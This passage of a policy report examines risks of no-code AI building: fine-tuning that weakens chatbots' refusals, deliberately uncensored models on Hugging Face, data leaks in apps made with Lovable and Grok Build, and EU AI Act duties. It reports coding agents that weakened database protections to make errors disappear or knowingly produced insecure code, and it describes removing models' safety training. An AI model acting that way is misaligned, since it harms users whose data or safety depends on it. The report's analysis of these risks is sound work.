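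Neither figure shows how many models were fine-tuned, or how many of those had their safety training weakened. Many derivatives are compressed copies or conversions to another file format, which involve no further training.

Hugging Face reported roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026 and did not mention a jump after Unsloth Studio came out in March. According to the news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), the total had passed 170,000 by the autumn report. If that count runs to the end of October, people were still adding about 200 a day.

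This is weak evidence against a sudden flood of new models. The clinic would have no reason to publish a chatbot trained on its patients' letters, so its model would not appear in these counts. Unsloth collects no usage data, so even its developers may not know how many models people have made with the Studio.

Deliberate removal of safety training increased after it became easier. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had intentionally removed safety training. Makers published about 89 such models a month until November 2025, when a program that automates the removal came into use, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, with newcomers arriving about three times as fast as before.

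The new program can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new models in early 2026. People made the rest, about 155 a month, in other ways or without recording the method, and that is still well above the earlier average of 89. Interest in such models was apparently growing anyway, though some of those with no recorded method may also have come from the program.

These makers wanted models without refusals, and a tool for removing refusals gave them that. Unsloth's users mostly want something else, and the number of models they weaken by accident depends on their data and settings as well as on the number of users.

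### How safe the published models are

Nobody seems to have tested a random sample of ordinary derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closest. The researchers started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and used keywords to narrow them to about 1,300. They then used a language model to check whether each derivative's description mentioned its task, training method, data and safety. For most of the original models, they chose three or four of the best-documented derivatives to test.

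That selection suits a test of a repair for weakened models, but it can't show how common weakened models are, because well-documented models are unusual and the researchers chose to include some whose refusals had been deliberately removed. An inexpensive study could estimate the weakened share to within about 7 percentage points by taking a random sample of 200 fine-tuned models and comparing each with its original on the same harmful requests.

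There is much more evidence about deliberate removal.

| Source | Models found on Hugging Face | How they were identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 among more than 700,000 | Machine learning, from a small set of known examples |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Keyword search, then a language model |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | More than 6,500 in July 2026 | Tags on the models |

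The originals and copies of these models that 10a Labs found made up less than half a percent of the site's public models in early 2026. But Lin and colleagues report that these models average 15,461 downloads each, while 85.6 percent of all models on the site have fewer than 200, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Hugging Face's figures. A few very popular models probably account for much of that high average. Automated programs also download models repeatedly, so these models certainly have fewer users than downloads.

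A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that models deliberately modified to remove their safety training complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. In a study by Cao and colleagues, eight models fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset with LoRA complied with between 13 and 68 percent. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning can evidently weaken safety training almost as much by accident as on purpose.

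It is harder to find out whether ordinary builders test their models before using them. Most published derivatives come with a model card, a page describing what the model is for and how its makers trained it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found that a derivative's card was on average half as long as the original's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A builder who lets software write the card has probably not run a careful safety test, but this is weak evidence because people can test a model without writing about it.

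A clinic may also start from a model that someone else has already modified, without realising it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe a growing number of intermediaries that fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. They also found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. If an intermediary has already weakened a model's safety training, comparing that model with the clinic's version would show no loss of refusals, because both would answer harmful requests.

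### Whether more weakened models mean more harm

An accidentally weakened clinic chatbot adds almost nothing to the risk of deliberate misuse, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one that a more skilled person has already made. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution goes well beyond this.

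Some of these models end up in harmful software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safety training. A language model it used for the analysis classified 25 percent of them as malicious by design, but no human checked the model's accuracy. The number of new applications began rising quickly in mid-2025, months before the automated removal program appeared. 10a Labs attributes the rise to software that made such models easier to run. If that is right, easier use contributed more to the rise than easier removal of safety training.

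Open models are also becoming more capable. The leading ones reach the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, according to the Hugging Face report that Ifeng summarises. In tests by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker describes, a recent open model, GLM-5.3, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone. This problem is serious, but it would exist even without no-code fine-tuning.

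Fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safety training puts other people at risk. A patient who asks her clinic's chatbot about mixing painkillers with alcohol isn't looking for an unrestricted model, and she trusts the answer because it comes from her clinic. The thousands of unrestricted models available elsewhere don't change her risk.

Many fine-tuned models could lose their refusals without hurting anyone. A model that copies dates from letters into a spreadsheet never gets a request it ought to refuse. If staff read every reply before sending it, they would usually catch a dangerous one. Refusals can also get in the way, for instance when a security company needs realistic examples of scam messages. Losing refusals by accident matters when a chatbot talks freely with the public and nobody checks its answers.

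The extra harmful answers per month from such chatbots would be

*B* × *p* × *m* × *h* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

*B* is the number of additional people who fine-tune a chatbot because of no-code tools, and *p* is the share who open it to the public. *m* is the number of messages each public chatbot gets per month, and *h* is the share that are harmful requests. *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the shares of harmful requests the chatbot complies with after and before fine-tuning. Suppose there are 1,000 additional builders, a tenth of them open their chatbots to the public, and each public chatbot gets 10,000 messages a month, one in 1,000 of them harmful. If fine-tuning raises compliance from 1 to 25 percent, the chatbots give 240 more harmful answers a month, out of a million messages.

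Only the compliance rates here resemble measured values. The other numbers are invented, and the true result could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. The formula also assumes that these builders would otherwise have used the original chatbot, perhaps with a good prompt. If they would have built nothing, *c*₀ should be zero, but then any good the chatbots do should count too.

The argument that easier fine-tuning erodes safety training is therefore plausible for small builders' public chatbots, but it is a weak explanation of criminal use. Data on how many of these chatbots exist and how often their builders test them would make the argument much stronger.

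### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

One way to protect an open model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Language models get most of their knowledge from the enormous amounts of text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse fairly quickly, but it has to teach missing knowledge from scratch.

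The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it weakened two other safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted all but one of the attacks better than the alternatives did. Combining filtering with the other safeguards gave stronger protection.

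Filtering would do little to protect the clinic's patients. It works for specialised knowledge that most users never need, but a chatbot needs only ordinary knowledge to help forge a prescription or answer a suicidal patient badly. A developer can't filter out everything about medicines and still have a model useful to a clinic. Filtering also has to happen before release, so it can't make safer the open models people have already downloaded. A filtered model might still find dangerous material through web search, which Unsloth's app offers.

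A repair applied after fine-tuning is better suited to cases where safety training is weakened by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that requires no further training, meant for organisations that reuse a fine-tuned model without knowing exactly how it was trained. Anyone who wanted an unsafe model could leave the patch out. But the clinic manager isn't trying to defeat her own chatbot's safety training, so her safeguard needs to be on by default but doesn't need to withstand 10,000 steps of attack.

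### Licences and hub rules

Some developers restrict what people may do with their open models. Google's Gemma licence, as quoted by Laufer and colleagues, forbids uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Restrictions on use don't address accidents very well, because a clinic could follow the licence and still end up with a chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests.

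The restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify the models. Laufer and colleagues compared the listed licences of 320,065 derivatives with those of the models they came from. About 48,000 (15 percent) differed, and most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The Gemma licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. A clinic that downloads one of these derivatives would see only the permissive licence and might never learn of the original restrictions.

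Many developers impose few licence restrictions. More than 80 percent of Chinese open models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures published by 钛媒体 (TMTPost, 2026).

Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, users must also take steps before uploading to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse, and Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of the banned purposes, so applying the policy takes a lot of judgement. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down one model advertised for cyberattacks but left up others by the same maker, and it didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why.

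Removing a model often doesn't get rid of it, because users copy it or re-upload it to other sites. For each original model that 10a Labs found, other users had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often under separate accounts. In July 2025, 404 Media found thousands of models imitating real people that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, deleted them.

Warnings on the site wouldn't help the clinic much. Makers can tag a model as unsuitable for some audiences, which shows visitors a pop-up they can dismiss with one click. Lin and colleagues found this tag on only 16.5 percent of the models they identified. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code and shows the results before download, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* guide. The scan protects the clinic's computer, but a chatbot that has lost its refusals would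 pass because it contains no malicious code.

Testing what a model does would be more useful, and a recent experiment with images suggests that hubs could automate it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) plainly prompted nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did so. The finding drew attention from EU and UK regulators, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically finds apps on the site that can produce such images.

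Hugging Face could do something similar for language models. Sending ten harmful requests to each of about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would produce only 2,000 answers to score, although the largest models would cost more to run. The site could then show when a derivative refuses less often than its original, without judging whether anyone intended this. That would warn a clinic choosing a starting model, but checking the chatbot that the clinic trains and keeps on its own computer would require a test inside the training software.

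## Private data exposed by apps made with AI builders

An app can harm a clinic's patients if strangers can read its database, even if its chatbot works perfectly. The fault is in the software around the model, so checks on the trained model can't find it, and many of the affected apps may contain no AI model at all. Exposed data has more evidence from real use than any other risk of building without code. In 2026, several security companies found private data in apps that were already online.

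### How a missing rule opens a database

Suppose the clinic manager has Lovable build a page where patients can see and rebook their appointments. Lovable most often connects its apps to Supabase, a database hosting service. The page runs in the patient's browser and requests data directly from the database with a key that anyone can copy from the page's source code. Only the access rules in the database decide whether a visitor can read their own records or everyone's (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*).

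Imagine that the clinic's database has three patients.

| Row | Patient | Email | Reason for visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anna | anna@example.com | Diabetes check |
| 2 | Ben | ben@example.com | Depression |
| 3 | Carla | carla@example.com | Pregnancy test |

An access rule is a condition that the database tests on each row before sending it. Developers call this row-level security.

| Access rule | Rows Anna can read | Rows a stranger can read |
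| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Anyone with an account may read the table | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3, after signing up |
| Patients may read their own row | 1 | None |

The manager could easily miss the difference, because if she logs in as Anna to test the page, it requests only Anna's appointments and looks the same under all three rules. A stranger can use the same key to request the whole table. Bad rules can also let strangers change records. According to the official record of a 2025 Lovable vulnerability, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attackers could read or write to any table of an affected site without logging in.

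A correct rule can still expose too much because it applies to whole rows. Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) gives the example of an app that lets everyone read its users' profiles so that their names and pictures appear. If the same table contains phone numbers, visitors can request those too, even though the page never shows them.

### How many apps expose private data

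Crissy Field, a Hamburg security company, studied Lovable apps with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported the results on November 3, 2026. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. According to Cornelißen, 24,664 of these sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those sent records containing email addresses.

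The exposed data included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails from one company to its customers. The researchers did not download whole databases, so the true amounts may be larger.

Sending records without a login is often harmless. A shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but some of these were public contact addresses or test data, so 7,403 is not a count of confirmed leaks. *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) also uses that figure, while *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports about 4,000 leaking apps, which may be a stricter count. Crissy Field also sells security reviews, and it says its sample does not represent all Lovable apps.

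Another security company, Claroc, looked at Grok Build, an app builder from Elon Musk's Grok line of AI products. It found more than 35,000 apps that anyone could open without signing in. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* reports that these exposed a sales map with almost 600 important customers and the medical data of a patient in intensive care. A time-tracking app had the passwords of 18 accounts in its public code. Another app automatically made anyone who signed up a member of the company's team, with access to its customer data. The exposed data also included 3,784 medical exams, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026).

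The security company RedAccess found the problem while studying employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. It searched for apps and pages made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, and Axios confirmed that several apps were exposed. Two summaries of WIRED's report on the same research use the number differently. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026) describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security controls. ProPakistani's *Thousands of AI-Made Apps are Leaking Personal Data Online* (2026) adds that roughly 40 percent of them exposed sensitive information, which would be about 2,000 apps.

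A fourth company, UpGuard, tested websites that use Supabase, regardless of who built them. It requested a table called "users" from each site's database, according to Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*. This method would miss a clinic that kept its records in a table called "patients".

| Company and what it searched | What it counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crissy Field: 34,545 Lovable apps using Supabase | Apps with readable email addresses | 7,403 | 21% |
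| UpGuard: about 300,000 websites using Supabase | Databases with readable personal data | 9,104 | 3% |
| Claroc: over 35,000 open Grok Build apps | Apps with private data, estimated from a sample | 650–800 | 2% |
| RedAccess: 380,000 public apps and pages | Apps with sensitive data | About 2,000 or 5,000 | 0.5% or 1.3% |

The shares differ so much partly because the companies counted different things. Crissy Field reported the highest share and used the loosest sign of a leak. Claroc and RedAccess counted only apps and pages that were already public, so their figures can't be used to estimate what share of all apps made with these builders leak private data. Still, even the lowest estimates amount to hundreds or thousands of apps.

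These surveys measured what data strangers could read, not whether anyone stole it. Handelsblatt reported that data thieves could have exploited the Lovable apps for at least a year, which doesn't establish that they did. The surveys also weren't designed to find harm from a chatbot's bad advice or an agent's wrong action, although the data RedAccess found did include logs of people's conversations with chatbots.

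App stores don't necessarily catch such faults before users install an app. According to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*, Apple apparently checks mainly for malware and compliance with its development rules, and does not inspect the servers and databases behind an app. The article covers AI apps that exposed user data, but its claim that many of their makers used AI to build them is an assumption.

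### An audit of 200 apps

The companies looked at apps from the outside, while Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, also read the source code. "Vibe coding" means describing an app and letting an AI agent write it. They searched GitHub for traces of Lovable and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found 74,800 projects. After removing small, incomplete and unsuitable ones, they kept those that AI had started and in which it had made at least 90 percent of the changes and written at least 90 percent of the code. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 web apps that were online. They picked 200 of these at random.

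Automated audits produce many false alarms, so Deng and colleagues filtered the results in several steps.

| Step | Reported faults remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Four AI audits of each app | 11,150 |
| Merging duplicates and dropping faults that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| An AI agent traces each fault and tries a harmless attack on the live app | 1,287 |
| Two of the researchers independently check the code and the live app | 1,186 |

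Human reviewers rejected only 8 percent of the faults that had passed the agent's check, so the agent had apparently removed most of the false alarms. To look for missed faults, two outside researchers audited 20 apps without seeing the earlier reports and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues conclude that they missed fewer than 15 percent of faults. But they calculated that figure with a rule that treats the 20 apps as independent trials, so it is an upper limit on the share of apps with a missed fault, not the share of faults missed.

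Of the 200 apps, 182 (91 percent) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers found broken access control, the category that includes missing database rules, in 64 percent. They rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities high or critical. One healthcare provider's app exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 64 percent figure is much higher than any share in the companies' surveys. The gap is plausible because access control covers more than reading data. For example, an app that lets one patient cancel another's appointment has broken access control even if it exposes no private data.

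The study did not audit comparable apps written by people, so it doesn't show that AI builders do worse than a web developer the clinic might have hired. It also covers only apps with public source code, and some of their makers were probably programmers, since Claude Code is popular with developers. But Lovable apps and Claude Code apps had similarly high rates of vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't depend on one tool.

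### The user, the code or the default

Deng and colleagues also examined how each vulnerability arose. In 55.5 percent of cases, the app needed a protection that the user's request didn't mention, and the agent left it out. Another 14.7 percent came from shortcuts that suit a demonstration, such as fake encryption. In one app, the agent logged in anyone who entered a registered email address and left a note to add a password check later, but the app went online without one.

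The user's instructions were unsafe in only 0.8 percent of cases, although the researchers could count these only when the project's files had preserved the instruction. Another 6.1 percent depended on a step left to the user, such as keeping a database backup out of a public folder. Most of the faults were therefore in the generated code. A clinic manager could have asked for the missing protections only if she had known they existed.

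Lovable holds its users responsible for security. Its documentation says they must make sure their app is secure enough for its purpose. The company disputed the 2025 vulnerability record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. When Handelsblatt asked about the newer findings, Lovable called them an industry-wide problem. That may well be true, but it doesn't help users who can't read the code. Deng and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and capability.

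The main problem with Grok Build was its default sharing setting. When users published an app to share it with colleagues, anyone with the link could open it by default, according to Claroc. The links contained random names, but opening one leaves a trace in the internet's address directory, and some services collect these traces and make them searchable. Strangers could therefore find an app even if nobody had shared its link. The provider replied that apps start out private and that users have to publish them explicitly. This is correct, but a manager who publishes a staff rota for five colleagues probably doesn't expect the whole internet to have access. RedAccess's researchers also found that some builders made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and that search engines listed many of these apps.

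In April 2026, a missing ownership check in Lovable's own systems let people with an account read other users' projects, mainly those from before November 2025, according to SQ Magazine. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) says the flaw exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable first denied a breach and said chats in public projects were meant to be visible, then reversed the change that had made them readable, according to Borecraft (2026). Some projects also contained powerful database keys, so a clinic whose project included one could have had its patients' data exposed even if its access rules were perfect.

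### What safer defaults can change

Supabase changed its default on October 30, 2026. Apps can no longer reach a new table through Supabase's public data connection unless someone allows it. Existing tables keep their current access, so apps that were already leaking data will continue to do so until their owners act. Crissy Field's data end in September, too early to show whether the change helps. The Grok Build apps went offline after Claroc's findings, IBTimes UK reports.

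An AI agent can also undo a safe default. If a new table is closed, the app shows an error, and the quickest way to remove the error is to open the table to everyone. Deng and colleagues attribute 8.4 percent of the vulnerabilities to fixes in which the agent weakened a protection to get something working.

Lovable has added security scans. Plushcap's *lovable vulnerability explained how 170 apps were exposed* summarises criticism that an early version did not check whether access rules worked. A scan that checks only whether a rule exists would not flag the second rule in the clinic's example, which lets anyone with an account read everything. Lovable now runs a quick scan for missing rules and other problems whenever a user publishes an app. Users have to start the more thorough scan themselves, and Lovable says neither guarantees complete security.

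The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability was introduced, and had an agent redo the task. They did this three times for each of eight set-ups. The standard set-up used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request like one a non-expert might write.

| Change to the standard set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
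| --- | --- |
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for an app that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Writing a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The small differences could easily be due to chance, because repeated runs of the same task often gave the same result, so the 210 runs per set-up provide less evidence than 210 independent runs would. The drop to 11 percent is much harder to attribute to chance. The clinic manager could get this benefit by adding a few words to her request. She would probably do worse if she copied technical instructions she didn't understand, since the agent tended to follow them literally and use less of its own judgement about security. OpenAI has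 since released stronger models, and these results may not apply to them.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault came back, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Deng and colleagues recommend that tools block such an app until the agent fixes the problem, instead of leaving the user to interpret a warning.

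## The EU AI Act: when someone who adapts a model becomes its provider

Lovable makes its users responsible for the security of code they can't read. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, can put non-experts in a similar position. A clinic that builds its own AI system can have the same duties as a company that sells one, although the heaviest duties don't apply yet.

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

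Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A clinic that trains a classifier with Google's AutoML and runs it on its own patients is therefore both provider and deployer, even if it never shares the model. The Act makes no exception for builders who have never studied machine learning.

### How Article 25 makes someone a provider

Most of a provider's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams and sorting job applications as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe. The amount of training doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The clinic's missed-appointment predictor probably isn't high-risk, but a model that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first would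 be.

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways that a deployer or other third party who starts from someone else's finished system can become the provider of a high-risk system.

| What the builder does | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Puts their own name on a high-risk system | A school offers a bought exam marker under the school's name |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | A clinic retrains a bought glaucoma classifier on its own photographs |
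| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A school sets up a general chatbot to mark exams |

Retraining the glaucoma classifier is a substantial modification only if the seller did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the seller had planned for some retraining, a clinic that stayed within that plan would not become the provider.

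A school could build the exam marker without training a model, just by writing a prompt for a general chatbot, and would arguably still become the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear how broadly this applies. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

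When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for that system but must help the new one. It must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot's terms include such a sentence, a school that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system could have to meet all of a provider's duties without this help.

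The rule on suppliers is also awkward for small builders. The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each supplier of its models and tools, specifying what information and help the supplier will give. The exemption for open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, so, read literally, the rule would require a school that builds an exam-marking system from a downloaded Qwen model to have a written agreement with Alibaba.

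### What applies in December 2026

Article 25 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with the other main rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| AI literacy and the first prohibitions | February 2, 2025 |
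| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as scoring exams | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

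Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which means knowing enough to use a system sensibly. They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, because the 2026 amendments softened the duty.

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), enforcement of the rules that already apply began in August 2026, but national enforcement can start only in countries that have set up their authorities.

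Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. These standards turn broad legal requirements into procedures that a builder can follow. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. That seems fair about the duties, which are mostly unchanged. But the extra time is more useful to a small clinic than to a large company, because the clinic has no compliance department to work out what the Act requires before the standards exist.

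Systems already in use are exempt for longer. If the clinic puts its classifier into service before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This exemption could discourage maintenance. A clinic that buys a new camera should test its model again and probably retrain it. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, the clinic would take on every duty of a high-risk provider, which it could avoid by continuing to use the outdated model. Retraining with the same settings on newer photographs may not count as such a change, but the clinic would want to know that before retraining.

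### The one-third test

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for such a model after someone else has fine-tuned it. Two months before the Commission published its guidelines, White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) still left open how much fine-tuning makes a new model and how a business could tell.

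Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality ...", as quoted by PYMNTS. The main sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

The test still appears to apply in December 2026. It was never part of the Act, and the July amendments did not change the definitions of a provider or a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April. Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated July 18, 2026, exactly a year after the originals, which could be a misprint or an update. Whether the guidelines were updated would matter to a company near the threshold, but no-code fine-tuning falls far below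 it.

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, every weight is used in about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

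| Training | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tuning run would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. A graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would finish the run in under three hours but would need about 150 years to reach the threshold. Ten million tokens is also a high estimate for the clinic. Its 500 letters might come to 150,000 tokens, in which case the threshold would be more than 30 million times the computation the clinic used.

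Many developers don't publish how much computing they used to train their models. The guidelines have fallback thresholds for a builder who can't find out or estimate this figure, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For most models, the fallback is a third of 10²³ operations. The fine-tuning run is still about 70,000 times too small to reach it.

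None of these numbers measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions removed many of its refusals, while training it on the same number of maths problems did not. Both runs used a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so the one-third test does not distinguish between them.

### Is computing the right measure?

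The test is useful because a builder can apply it before training starts, by multiplying three numbers, whereas nobody can predict what training on 500 letters will do to a chatbot's refusals. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether a model counts as general-purpose under a related rule. The Commission set the threshold high so that most people who build on existing models would not have to do the paperwork.

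A lower threshold would do little for safety. Ordinarily, a model provider must write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A clinic could meet all of these duties and still offer a chatbot that helps patients forge prescriptions. Only providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, have to evaluate and reduce the dangers their models pose.

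One objection to the test is that it measures effort, even though fine-tuning can make a model dangerous with almost no effort. The test also leaves a gap in responsibility. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model and the developer's duties still cover it. If a clinic does the same fine-tuning, it owes no duties for the model, and the developer may never learn that the new version exists.

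The guidelines are also vaguer than the one-third figure suggests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission judges a "significant change" case by case. Someone who removed the refusals from one of the most capable open models might greatly change its systemic risk with very little computing. Under the guidelines' general wording, that person could become the provider. The Commission's FAQ suggests otherwise, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

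A sensible compromise would keep the computing test for the paperwork and, for chatbots used by the public, add a test that compares how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after it is adapted. Regulators would have to choose the requests and decide how large a drop in refusals is acceptable, which is harder than applying the one-third computing threshold. But the added test could detect a loss of refusals that the computing test can't.

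### A clinic with its own image classifier

Suppose an eye clinic in the EU builds a glaucoma classifier like the one Bachir and colleagues made and uses it to decide which patients need a specialist. The one-third test does not apply, because the classifier performs only one task. The clinic is the provider of an AI system it made for its own use, and the system is also a medical device.

Medical device law applies to the clinic now, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. Software that a company sells for diagnosis usually needs approval from an independent assessor. Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation exempts hospitals and clinics from this when they make a device and use it only on their own patients, but it sets conditions:

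- The device must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The clinic must make and use it under a suitable quality management system.
- The clinic must show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.
- It must document the design and performance, publish a declaration about the device, and review how well it works in practice.
- It can't pass the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

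The third condition could end the project, because the clinic can't use the exemption if a company sells an approved glaucoma classifier that works equally well on these patients, even if the clinic's own model was free. Under the last condition, a doctor can't give the model to a friend's practice across the street.

The AI Act has no such exemption for systems that people make for themselves, but the medical device exemption may carry over. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that AI medical devices remain under the high-risk rules after the amendments. But a device is high-risk only if the law governing it requires an outside assessment, and the clinic's own device doesn't need one. On a literal reading of the Act, the clinic's classifier would therefore not be high-risk, even though an identical one from a company would be. A clinic should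 ask its national authority before relying on this reading.

Lighter rules can be justified for devices used only within one clinic, because the model has to work only for that clinic's patients and cameras. The risk is that the people least able to spot a flawed test score also get the least outside checking.

If the high-risk rules apply, the clinic will need to show that its test was fair. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system. An evaluation is hard to call independent if the test set contains photographs of patients who also appear in the training data.

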